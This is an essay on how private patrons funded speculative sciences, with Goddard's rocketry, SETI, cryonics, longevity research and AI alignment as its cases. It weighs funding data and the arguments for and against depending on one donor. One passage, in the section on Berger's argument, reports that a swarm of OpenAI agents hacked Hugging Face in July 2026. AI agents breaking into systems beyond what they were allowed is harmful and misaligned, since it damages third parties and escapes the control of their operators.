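# Speculative sciences that depended on a few patrons: SETI, longevity research, cryonics, early rocketry and AI alignment

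## Five fields that began on private money

Some fields of research began with money from one or a few rich donors because government agencies and the scientists who review grant applications declined to support them. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has relied mostly on such money since 1993. Cryonics and the first liquid-fuel rockets also depended on it. AI alignment (the attempt to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend) and research on slowing human ageing have depended on it to differing degrees. The donors paid for telescopes, laboratories, machinists and lawyers. People who study these fields disagree about whether the money also narrowed the questions researchers asked, weakened the checks on their answers, damaged their reputation, or left them unable to continue when the donor stopped giving.

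### Patrons, speculative science and dependence

A patron here means a private donor, a family or a donor-controlled foundation that pays for research it has chosen. The definition excludes membership societies that pool thousands of small gifts. It also excludes investors, such as Laurance Rockefeller when he put $500,000 into the rocket company Reaction Motors in 1947 and received 21 per cent of the firm, according to the economist MacDonald (2014) in *The Long Space Age*. The best-known backers of cryonics are a borderline case because they spent the revenue of a dietary supplement business. They count as patrons because, although the money came from customers, the two owners decided where it went.

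Speculative science is research towards a goal that most experts of the time think remote, unproven or impossible. The label describes expert opinion, which can be wrong. According to *God Pity A One-Dream Man*, an American Heritage biographical essay on the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, responsible scientists in 1901 still believed, wrongly, that a rocket needed air behind it to push against. Astronomers' 2010 survey of priorities for the coming decade called the detection of a SETI signal "certainly a long shot" but worth some telescope time. The historian McCray (2012) groups life extension with space colonies and nanotechnology among the technological visions that came out of California from the 1970s, and observes that such ideas helped create privately funded institutes. AI alignment was much more speculative in its early years than it is now.

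Single-donor dependence means that no other funder could sustain a field, or a group within it, if its main funder left. The working test is whether any other funder could then become the majority funder. Economists would call the extreme case a monopsony, a market with one buyer.

The number of donors is a poor guide to whether a field passes the test. Goddard had at least four sources of grants, but none of the others could have replaced the financier Daniel Guggenheim. Around 1930, Guggenheim paid $25,000 as the first year's instalment, while the Carnegie Institution of Washington was offering $5,000 and the Smithsonian Institution had been giving $500 at a time. SETI today has only two very large patrons but comes closer to passing. One has been giving about $10 million a year, and the other left a $200 million endowment, which would yield $8–10 million a year at a payout of 4 or 5 per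 cent. However, the endowment belongs to one institute, which has no obligation to rescue a programme run elsewhere.

The test also has to specify a budget. Almost any donor could become the majority funder of a field that had shrunk to two people, so the question has to be whether new funding could sustain the work at roughly its present size and arrive before the reserves run out. The answer for a field may differ from the answer for the groups inside it, because a large field with many funders can still contain laboratories that would close within a year if one foundation withdrew its support.

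### The fields

SETI looks for technosignatures, which are detectable signs of technology beyond Earth, such as radio signals, laser pulses, waste heat or artefacts. NASA ran a programme until 1993, when Congress cancelled it less than a year after observations began. In *Searches for Technosignatures*, Wright (2019) blames the lack of federal support on political grandstanding, confusion with UFO enthusiasts and NASA's later fear of provoking Congress again. Wright is an astronomer in the field and was arguing for public money, but the grant record supports the complaint. Wright could find only nine federal grants for actual searches since 1993, worth $4.7 million in total. Most of the other funding came from patrons, above all the estate of the electronics engineer Barney Oliver, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the investor Yuri Milner and, most recently, the estate of the Qualcomm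 co-founder Franklin Antonio.

Longevity research aims to slow, halt or reverse biological ageing rather than treat the diseases of old age one at a time. Public funders of medicine mostly divide their budgets by disease or organ, so ageing research has no obvious place in them, and a long history of quack remedies made reviewers wary. But the United States has had a National Institute on Aging since 1974, so patrons added to public money more than they replaced it, and the field probably depends on patrons the least of the five. The most prominent patron was Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, who gave through a medical foundation. Paul Glenn, an investor, had set up a foundation for the biology of ageing decades earlier.

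Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) reports that companies had preserved only about 250 people. Mainstream scientists doubt that revival will ever be feasible. Muehlhauser's tentative impression is that early advocates courted the press before they had done much technical work and disparaged cryobiologists, the scientists who study living tissue in the cold, who then worked to keep them out of the profession. The field survived largely on philanthropy. The most important donors seem to have been Saul Kent and Bill Faloon, who owned a supplement business. Biostasis' tribute *Saul Kent* ranks them above all other backers of research on cryonics and life extension, but its writer worked for the cryonics company Alcor, which Kent's money had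 helped to defend in court. The ranking is believable for cryonics but doubtful for ageing research.

Early American rocketry was almost entirely the work of one man, Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts. He wanted to reach space, though in print he wrote mainly about lifting instruments higher than balloons could carry them. According to NASA, by 1915 he was thinking of giving up because nobody else thought the work promising. In January 1917 the Smithsonian gave him $5,000 from a fund for atmospheric research. Newspapers then seized on a passage he had written about sending flash powder to the moon. *Goddard and the 1920s space craze*, by Launius and Coopersmith, describes the public scepticism and ridicule that followed. The armed services were interested in rockets as weapons but not in reaching space. Goddard received large-scale support only in 1930, after the aviator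 Charles Lindbergh persuaded Guggenheim to fund him.

AI alignment started with a few researchers when most computer scientists thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about and public agencies had no programme that fitted it. The main patrons have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends where most of that money goes. AI companies now employ many alignment researchers, so it is mainly the independent groups that may depend on patrons. The comparison with older fields comes partly from Open Philanthropy itself. Muehlhauser, who was on its staff, chose cases such as cryonics partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk.

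### How much money, and in whose dollars

These sums are hard to compare because different ways of converting old dollars give very different answers. MacDonald uses two methods. One adjusts for the pay of production workers, on the grounds that skilled labour is the main cost of space exploration. The other finds the sum that would be the same share of the economy today. For the Lick Observatory in California, which a property magnate paid for in the 1870s, Salter (2017), reviewing MacDonald's later book, reports $188 million on an index suited to large capital works and over $1.5 billion as a share of the economy.

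Estimates of Goddard's funding show the same spread. American Heritage puts his grants at $209,940 between 1917 and 1941, and says this was more than any other American scientist received for a single project before the Second World War. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is between three and four million dollars in 2015 money. Quartz, drawing on MacDonald's book, gives $73 million, with 65 per cent of it from private sources. Quartz does not state its method, but its figure for the Lick Observatory is based on share of the economy, so its figure for Goddard presumably is too.

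The two totals also seem to cover different funding. American output in 2015 was a little over 200 times that of a typical year in the 1930s. Scaled up by the same ratio, $209,940 becomes about $45 million, close to the roughly $47 million in private funding implied by Quartz's percentage. The rest of the larger total is probably the military contracts that Salter mentions and American Heritage appears to leave out. If so, the sources disagree less than they first appear to, and Goddard depended on patrons somewhat less than one would conclude from the grant total alone.

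In the table, an asterisk marks a sum on which sources disagree.

| Field | Main patrons | Years | Approximate sums and price basis | How support ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI | Yuri Milner; Franklin Antonio's estate; earlier, Paul Allen and Barney Oliver's estate | Mostly private since 1993; Milner from 2015; Antonio bequest announced 2023 | Milner: $100m pledged over ten years. Antonio: $200m. Allen and Oliver: over $10m each. Federal grants, 1993–2019: $4.7m*. All in dollars of the day | Milner's programme still running in late 2026, past its first ten years; Antonio's gift is an endowment |
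| Longevity research | Larry Ellison's medical foundation; Paul Glenn's foundation | Glenn from 1965; Ellison 1998–2013 | Hundreds of millions of dollars from Ellison, in dollars of the day | Ellison's foundation stopped making new ageing grants in 2013; public money and other donors remain |
| Cryonics | Saul Kent and Bill Faloon | 1980s to the present | No reliable total; one court case alone cost over $100,000, in dollars of the day | Alcor has since cryopreserved Kent; Faloon's support continues |
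| Early rocketry (Goddard) | Daniel Guggenheim, then the family's foundation; on a smaller scale, the Smithsonian | 1917–1941; Guggenheim money from 1930 | All grants: $209,940, in dollars of the day. Guggenheim part: $183,500*, same basis. Total including military money: $73m*, apparently as a share of the 2015 economy | Grants ended in 1941; Goddard spent the war on Navy work |
| AI alignment | Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving | From 2015 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, in dollars of the day | Continuing |

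Sources disagree on whether SETI had any federal support after NASA withdrew. The Space Review, writing at the time of Milner's pledge, described the field as relying exclusively on private funding. Wright's list of grants is more detailed and should be preferred, though the public share, at about $260,000 a year, was tiny beside Milner's. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes the $100 million as a commitment, not an audited account of spending. The Antonio figure comes from Inside Philanthropy's *A Major Bequest Finally Puts the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2023). The Sands Point Preserve Conservancy, which looks after a former Guggenheim estate, puts the family's funding at $183,500, though a figure of $188,500 also circulates. Either is nearly nine-tenths of the grants that American Heritage counts.

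### Four outcomes

Agenda breadth is the number of distinct questions and methods in a field that receive substantial funding. A field does well on this measure if rival approaches get funded, including some the patron thinks unlikely to work. It does badly if specialists have published plausible methods that nobody tries for decades while one favoured method gets nearly all the money. Wright makes a complaint of this kind about several SETI strategies first proposed around 1960. But narrowness should count against a patron only if the budget could have covered more approaches, and a few thousand dollars a year will not pay for two competing rocket designs.

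Rigour is how far researchers publish their results, let outsiders check them and expose them to tests they could fail. Open data and published failures count as signs of rigour. Goddard's habit of sending unpublished reports to the Guggenheim Foundation and to Lindbergh counts against it, however good the engineering was. A research programme whose claims no experiment could disprove would also lack rigour.

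A field has legitimacy when other scientists, governments and the public all accept it as proper science. These groups do not always agree. For example, SETI has long been popular with the public and unwelcome at NASA. Signs of legitimacy include university posts, doctorates, membership of professional societies and the right to compete for public grants. SETI was doing badly on doctorates in 2019, when Wright could name only five people who had ever earned an American doctorate in the physical sciences with SETI as its main subject. Most of these fields needed patrons because they already had a poor reputation, so low standing counts against a patron only if the money damaged the field's reputation or kept it from recovering.

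Survival after donor exit is how well a field continues after a patron's support stops, whether because the patron dies, runs out of money or loses interest, or because a fixed term ends. A field has survived well if, some years later, its core staff are still working and its equipment and data are still in use, all on someone else's money. Survival is a weaker sign of health than the other outcomes, because a field that has failed fair tests ought to shrink, and a large enough endowment could keep it going anyway.

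### Three views of the patron

One view is that patrons make speculative sciences possible, because they fund long shots that public agencies and peer reviewers turn down. Critics argue that relying on a single patron damages a field, because its questions, standards and survival then depend on one donor's judgement and fortunes. A third view is that a field's success depends mainly on whether its goal is feasible and how its members conduct themselves, and less on its patron. Someone could hold more than one of these views about the same case, for example that a patron founded a field and later stunted it.

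## The case for private patrons

The argument for patrons starts with how public agencies choose what to fund. They usually send each proposal to several experts and average the scores, so an idea that half the panel loves and half thinks hopeless loses to one that everybody finds decent. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to earn consistently high ratings, and so to win funding. Reviewers may also dwell on risks. In an experiment with mock critiques, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

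The largest body of evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 cycles of its standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. They had no data on rejected applications, so they looked at whether NIH renewed existing grants. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant's papers were either big hits or failures, whether the papers disrupted earlier work, how far the scientist had moved from previous research, and how far the work stood apart from the rest of the field. On every measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 9.5 to 24.4 per cent in relative terms. Azoulay and Greenblatt regard this as a minimum, since many risky proposals never win a first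 grant, but they accept that some penalty may be deserved. Novelty is different from risk, and they found that NIH renewed novel grants more often than others.

A penalty of this size could hardly keep a whole field from getting public money, but fear of ridicule might, because officials answer to politicians. In 1825 President John Quincy Adams asked Congress for a national observatory and called Europe's observatories "light-houses of the skies", but Congress refused. In The Planetary Society's *The Long Space Age with Alex MacDonald* (2026), MacDonald recounts that opponents twisted the phrase, and that decades later people still used it to mock projects they thought unworthy of taxpayers' money. NASA's avoidance of SETI after 1993 looks like a modern example of this fear of ridicule.

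A donor can ignore both the panel and the politicians. Lindbergh secured Goddard's main funding by visiting one man. A donor can also wait longer than an agency that has to show results every few years. If the idea works, the state can take it over and fund it on a scale no donor could match. The political theorist Rob Reich, usually a critic of large-scale philanthropy, defends this sequence in Asterisk's debate *What should we do about all this AI money?* (July 2026), arguing that donors should pay for long-term experiments and then ask elected governments to adopt the successful ones. URA's *Research Policy Forum on Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026), from an association of research universities, likewise concludes that philanthropy is good at starting risky work but cannot replace federal money at scale.

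Private patrons are free to fund fields that public funders neglect, but most of them don't. Murray (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, found that donors to these universities strongly favoured translational medicine, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments, and warned that they might ignore other important fields. Medicine already has many public funders. Nor does the state always take over the funding of fields that patrons have supported. Cryonics has had patrons since the 1980s and still depends on them.

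### Who paid for American space exploration

MacDonald's *The Long Space Age* (2017) treats observatories as the first instruments of space exploration and argues that private money dominated the American effort until the middle of the twentieth century. MacDonald listed 40 observatories and endowments between 1820 and 1940 and attributed 96.6 per cent of the spending to private sources.

The private share includes more than patrons' money. The remaining 3.4 per cent matches the cost of two military observatories, West Point's and the Navy's, so everything else on the list must count as private. That includes the Cincinnati Observatory, whose founder sold memberships at $25 each, and a Philadelphia high school's observatory, which drew on surplus federal revenue. Very rich donors became the main funders only from about the 1870s.

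The percentages also depend on which of MacDonald's two conversions one uses. GDP has grown much faster than production workers' pay, partly because there are many more workers, so converting by share of GDP enlarges old sums more than converting by wages. For example, the Palomar Observatory, which the Rockefeller philanthropies paid for in 1928, cost about twice as much as the Lick Observatory of 1876 by wages ($386 million against $188 million) but less as a share of GDP ($1.2 billion against $1.5 billion). Converting by wages gives a better idea of how much work a patron's money bought, while the share of GDP better reflects how large a sacrifice it was.

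The same problem affects the widely repeated estimate that 65 per cent of Goddard's money was private. MacDonald's year-by-year figures give three different answers:

| Source of Goddard's funding, 1917–1943 | Dollars of the day | 2015 dollars, by wages | 2015 dollars, by share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private sources | $217,190 (49%) | $12.0m (57%) | $47.4m (65%) |
| Guggenheim money alone | $191,500 (43%) | $10.2m (49%) | $41.8m (57%) |
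| Army and Navy | $229,867 (51%) | $9.0m (43%) | $26.1m (35%) |

The private share rises because the Guggenheims mostly gave during the Depression, when the economy was small, and the Navy paid during the war, when it was large. The GDP method converts a Guggenheim dollar from 1938 to $207 and a Navy dollar from 1943 to $89. MacDonald also counts the Smithsonian as private, although Congress set it up to administer a private bequest. Without the Smithsonian's grants, the private share falls from 65 to 59 per cent.

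The years up to 1941 matter more for judging whether patrons started the field, because the wartime contracts were for rockets to help aircraft take off. Before those contracts, private sources supplied between 85 and 90 per cent of Goddard's money under all three methods, which supports the argument more strongly than the usual figure does.

The observatories are weaker evidence for private patronage than their cost suggests. Astronomy was not a speculative science, and European monarchs and governments were already paying for observatories at Greenwich, Paris and Pulkovo. American donors funded what their own government had declined to fund. They also preferred paying for buildings to paying for research. Cincinnati acquired one of the largest telescopes in the world but had no money left to use it for science. MacDonald does not claim that patrons were enough, and credits public money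 with making both robotic and human spaceflight possible. Public spending on space has been at least ten to a hundred times larger than private spending.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best quantitative evidence that patient, flexible funding leads to bolder work comes from the life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity spending almost $700 million a year, with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. The paper tested Manso's theory that people explore untried ideas when their backer tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and can commit to not withdrawing after a poor start.

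The institute came close to meeting those conditions. It typically appointed investigators for five years, usually renewed them at least once and let them change direction freely. It gave investigators it dropped two more years of funding while they looked for other support. Its first review was lenient and ended 15.5 per cent of appointments, while the second ended 28.3 per cent. NIH, by contrast, paid for specified projects and was less forgiving when they failed.

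Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators in traits such as career stage, earlier high-impact papers and NIH funding. They then measured how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

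By their preferred estimate, appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, the number among the most-cited 5 per cent by 55 per cent, and the number among the top 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work, after allowing for the papers' age. This result is the most persuasive, because if the institute had merely picked future stars, there would be no obvious reason for them to publish more unsuccessful papers. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, about when many ordinary grants would have come up for renewal.

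The main weakness is selection. Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the people the institute nearly appointed, so they could adjust only for differences they could observe. According to the science blog Nintil, the Howard Hughes group averaged 2.28 times as many top-1-per-cent papers as the prize winners before appointment, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. Career totals include the earlier papers, so this comparison understates the change, but the near-doubling still depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Nintil also disputes the paper's claim that NIH grants typically last three years, since fewer than a tenth are now that short. The Howard Hughes investigators also had bigger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

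Even if the estimates are right, they are weak evidence for relying on a single donor. Howard Hughes died in 1976, and an endowment funds the institute. Universities nominate candidates, and panels of eminent scientists choose among them, counting NIH grants in a candidate's favour. Such a panel would probably have rejected Goddard. The prize winners also had private money, from charities such as the Pew and Searle trusts, so the comparison doesn't test private against public funding. It supports long, flexible funding, which a government can also provide. NIH's small Director's Pioneer Award programme, for example, funds people for five years without requiring a detailed project.

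### Berger's argument about AI

Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, applied the case for patrons to AI in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that governments move too slowly to build safeguards for a technology changing this fast, and that AI companies should not regulate themselves. Philanthropy can pay for technical expertise in the meantime, and regulators can hire the experts later. Berger also thinks donors should support causes that seem weird and that most voters would never back, if the ethical case is strong.

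In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient had granted one of them, the non-profit Redwood Research, $36 million the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Berger said that this sort of infrastructure "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy.

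In the Asterisk debate, Berger went further than Reich, arguing that governments and markets neglect some public goods even when working as intended, because the people who would benefit have neither votes nor money. The people who need a malaria vaccine, for example, do not vote in American elections. On this view, a patron may have to keep funding the work permanently, because no government will ever take over.

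The breach shows that outside expertise, partly funded by a patron, was available when a company needed it. But Berger runs the organisation whose record is in question. TNW also questions how independent such scrutiny will remain, since much of the next wave of donations will come from people who own shares in the AI companies.

### What would have happened without the patron

Saying that something would not exist without its patron can mean that it would never have existed or that it would have arrived later. The second claim is more modest and much easier to investigate. One way to express a patron's contribution is to estimate how many years later somebody else would have paid for the work.

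The best way to measure how funding affects individual scientists is to compare people a funder backed with people it almost backed. In a proposal for Brookings (2023), Azoulay urged NIH to use its records of applications, including those it did not fund, and to run randomised trials of changes to peer review. A foundation could keep similar records of its near misses. The effect on whole fields is harder to measure because there are too few fields to compare this way, but other countries can sometimes serve as the comparison.

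Liquid-fuel rocketry would almost certainly have existed without the Guggenheims. Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, four years before the Guggenheim money arrived, on small grants from the Smithsonian and Clark University. The German military began paying for rocket development on a huge scale after one of Wernher von Braun's rockets reached 1.7 kilometres in 1934. In the United States, members of a society of rocket enthusiasts founded Reaction Motors in 1941 without a patron of Guggenheim's kind. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Philanthropy is Rocket Science*, from an association that promotes private giving, argues that without the Guggenheims the United States might have been an "also-ran" in aerospace, and that history would have gone differently if Germany or Russia had made the pioneering discoveries, but Germany was making many of them. At most, the Guggenheims gave the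 American work a head start of about a decade, and its value depends on whether later engineers built on Goddard's results.

The case for patrons is better with large American telescopes. Congress turned Adams down in 1825, and the federal government did not take the lead in paying for research observatories until after the Second World War. Patrons therefore seem to have brought such telescopes to the United States more than half a century earlier than the government would have. Astronomy as a whole gained less, because European states had their own observatories.

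Private patronage may also replace public money that a field would otherwise have received. Between 2003 and 2008, investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute submitted an average of 3.2 applications for standard NIH grants, against 5.1 for the comparison group, so some of the institute's money replaced public money they might have won. The same may be true of whole fields. Federal agencies gave SETI almost nothing after 1993, which suggests that it needed its patrons, but the agencies may have found it easier to refuse funding because they knew patrons were paying.

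Redwood is harder to judge than its funder suggests. The United States and Britain now have government AI safety institutes, although Berger says they have had trouble keeping staff. A useful assessment would compare what Redwood did in July 2026 with what those institutes could have done then, allowing for the possibility that they might otherwise have hired some of Redwood's researchers.

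## The case against depending on one patron

The case against depending on one patron concerns what happens after the first grant, when researchers have salaries and equipment to pay for and only one donor able to fund them. A critic can make this case and still accept that the Guggenheims gave American rocketry a head start and that Washington would not have paid for SETI after 1993. Organisation theorists and economists have each explained how suppliers who depend on one buyer start to offer what that buyer wants, and both explanations fit research reasonably well.

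### How a funder gains influence

Resource dependence theory starts from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that what an organisation does depends heavily on who controls the money, information and other resources it must get from outside. They took their account of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In the version given by Davis and Cobb (2009) in *Resource Dependence Theory*, A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1978 book, an organisation is more dependent when the resource is important, the supplier has more discretion over it, and fewer suppliers control it.

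A research group with one patron depends on that patron in all of these respects. Patrons are useful to speculative fields because they can fund work without approval from panels or politicians. It is hard to keep that benefit while limiting the patron's power, because both come from the patron's discretion.

A patron can influence a laboratory's research without giving orders. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that an organisation which meets one demand invites more, because the supplier expects the next one to succeed too. Pfeffer and Salancik also expected suppliers to influence who runs an organisation, and expected power inside it to go to whoever deals best with its most critical problem. If a laboratory's most critical problem is keeping its patron, the scientists who get on with the patron would gain more say over what their colleagues study.

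A patron and the recipient of its money can each have power over the other. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body, while Fisher needed General Motors' orders. A patron who wants rockets and knows of only one person building them is in a similar position. Having several funders can also constrain an organisation. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) stress a neglected point from the 1978 book, that an organisation's suppliers usually want different things and satisfying one limits what it can do for the others.

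Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed. Wry and colleagues looked at every article citing the book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011 and found that most cited it only in passing. They also report that tests of its predictions about mergers, alliances and company boards have largely supported them. Davis and Cobb point out that the early tests compared whole industries, which may reveal little about single firms. The evidence is mostly about companies, and while it is a good reason to expect patrons to have influence, it doesn't show how much they narrow a field.

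### A market with one buyer

Economists usually worry about monopsony, a term Joan Robinson introduced in 1933 for a market with a single buyer, because of its effect on prices. To buy more, a sole buyer who pays every seller the same price must raise that price for all of them, so it buys less and pays less than competing buyers would. For research, the effect on variety matters more than the effect on prices, since a donor normally wants more research and doesn't profit from underpaying scientists.

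Inderst and Shaffer (2007), in *Retail Mergers, Buyer Power and Product Variety*, modelled this effect for shops. After a merger, a retailer may commit to buying from a single supplier to bargain harder, which reduces variety. Suppliers who expect more mergers reduce it further by making their products more alike before any buyer has turned one down.

Scientists who depend on one funder have a reason to propose safer work. Suppose an application is worth writing only if it has at least a 10 per cent chance of success. A scientist who thinks the only funder has a 5 per cent chance of accepting an unusual idea will not write it up. With four funders, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts would be 18.5 per cent, and the scientist would apply. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) make the general point in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*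 that the mix of projects people develop depends partly on which kinds decision makers are likely to adopt.

Ideas lost in this way are very hard to count. Nobody submitted them, so they would not appear in the records of near misses that Azoulay wants funders to study. Applicants may also misjudge what a patron wants, and a patron with broad tastes could then receive a narrow range of proposals and conclude that the field has few ideas.

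The best attempt to model a field with one funder is a computer simulation in Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. It placed possible projects on a grid, with similar projects close together. The funder could estimate a project's value only if someone had already completed a project nearby. Researchers took grants of two to seven years and then tried to move to the best neighbouring project. Over 50 simulated years on large grids, a funder that chose by estimated merit produced less valuable knowledge than one that chose by lottery, because it kept paying for work close to what it already understood. A funder that split its money equally between the two methods still did better than one that used merit alone, even when it could judge projects somewhat less similar to completed ones.

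Avin warns against basing policy on one idealised model, in which all researchers are equally able and nobody shares findings before a grant ends. The simulation also compares only different ways a single funder could choose projects, not one funder with several. Its results suggest that a sole patron willing to fund some projects blindly could keep a field fairly broad, and that five foundations with the same idea of merit could keep it narrow.

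### Lewars's five arguments

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, wrote that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. He was writing about fields such as AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare, in which many groups could not replace Coefficient or the charity evaluator GiveWell as their main funder. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he advises large donors for a living and manages a fund.

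One programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can more or less determine whether an organisation survives. This also affects what organisations plan. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. That is an anecdote from an interested party, but resource dependence theory predicts this behaviour.

Even very good grantmakers have blind spots, and if there is only one funder, nobody else can pay for what it overlooks. A large foundation could try to correct for this internally, but Lewars thinks people disagree more usefully when they work in separate organisations. Sah and Stiglitz give a reason to agree. An organisation can in theory divide itself into independent units, but only if its leaders firmly commit not to intervene.

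Lewars also calls a dominant funder a single point of failure, because a scandal or a loss of wealth at one foundation would hit all its grantees at once. Lewars's example is the FTX Foundation, whose collapse along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it did great damage even though the foundation provided a fairly small part of the funding in these fields.

The argument about grant sizes seems to me the weakest of the five.

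One argument against depending on one patron is that no funder is suited to every kind of grant. A $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant to a new group need different checks, deadlines and tolerance for risk. Small organisations have reported long delays at GiveWell when they needed a quick answer before their money ran out. But a large foundation could fix much of this by setting up a separate team for small grants.

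Lastly, Lewars argues that a dominant funder influences which causes and organisations anyone evaluates, and that smaller organisations usually follow its assessments. If so, the number of funders in a field overstates the number of independent opinions.

Lewars concedes that new foundations would have drawbacks. Senior grantmakers are scarce, so new foundations might hire them away from existing ones, and they would probably make worse grants at first. If they all recruit from the same community, they may end up with the same views. Two funders can also accidentally pay for the same project, and avoiding this takes effort. Lewars replies that there are capable people elsewhere, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. That is a better answer for global health than for AI alignment, where grantmakers have to judge technical proposals.

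### If funders leave

Suppose, for illustration, that a patron has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that the patron leaves within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If four funders each supply a quarter of the money, face the same risk and leave independently, the chance that all four leave within ten years is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent, but the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent.

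On average the field loses 40 per cent of its money whether it has one funder or four. Having four changes the pattern of losses, and how much that helps depends on how much of its budget the field can do without. The table assumes that nobody replaces a funder who leaves.

| What the field needs to survive | Chance of collapse within ten years, independent exits | Same, if half of each funder's risk is shared |
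|---|---|---|
| Its only funder | 40% | 40% |
| Any one of four equal funders | 2.6% | 23% |
| Any two of the four | 18% | 25% |
| Any three of the four | 53% | 40% |
| All four | 87% | 73% |

A few theorists might get by on a quarter of their budget, so four funders are far safer for them than one. A group running an expensive telescope might need three-quarters of its budget, which would make it more likely to collapse with four independent funders than with one. Its best hope would be for the remaining funders to make up the difference, which is easier when each is large.

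The last column adds a shock, with a 2.5 per cent chance each year, that makes all four funders leave together. Each funder's separate risk is reduced to keep its total annual risk at 5 per cent. The chance of losing all four rises from 2.6 to 23 per cent, which removes more than half of the advantage over a single funder. If the shock accounted for four of the five percentage points, the chance would be 34 per cent and little of the advantage would remain. This is a realistic worry about Lewars's proposal, because many of the new donors would owe their fortunes to AI companies, and a crash in those companies' value would hit them all.

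Equal shares are another generous assumption. Goddard's smaller grants, for example, would have offered little protection if the Guggenheims had left.

### If funders misjudge

More funders also give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with something that affects everybody. If each relies on a private estimate of its value, the person with the highest estimate will be the one who acts. That estimate is probably too high, just as the winner of an auction has probably overpaid. The group is therefore biased towards action even if no individual member is.

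In their model, if each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 10 per cent, a single funder approves the harmful project 10 per cent of the time, but at least one of five independent funders approves it 41 per cent of the time. Having more funders also helps good projects. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project half the time, all five reject it 3 per cent of the time.

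Sah and Stiglitz worked out when this trade is worth making. They compared an organisation in which either of two people can approve a project with one in which both must agree. The two arrangements give different results only when the judges disagree, so the question is whether projects that divide them are worth doing on average. Letting either person approve is better if

a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂),

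where a is the share of proposals that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that one judge approves a good or a bad project. With the error rates above, p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 and p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.09. If good and bad proposals are equally common, letting either person approve is therefore better unless a bad project does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a good one does good.

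Extending the calculation shows that each extra funder helps less than the one before. If good and harmful projects are equally common and equally large in their effects, a second funder raises a good project's chance of funding by 25 percentage points and a harmful one's by 9. A fourth raises those chances by about 6 and 7 points, so the best number of funders is three. If harmful projects did three times as much damage as good ones did good, the best number would be one. Lewars tries to limit the worry by saying there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, but fifteen independent funders with these error rates would fund a harmful project 79 per cent of the time.

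How much the unilateralist's curse matters depends on the field. A SETI search that finds nothing, for example, mostly wastes the patron's money. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions usually limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later stages of testing are meant to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

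Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now see as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. The objection still has some force for speculative sciences, which may never start unless an unusually optimistic funder can act alone.

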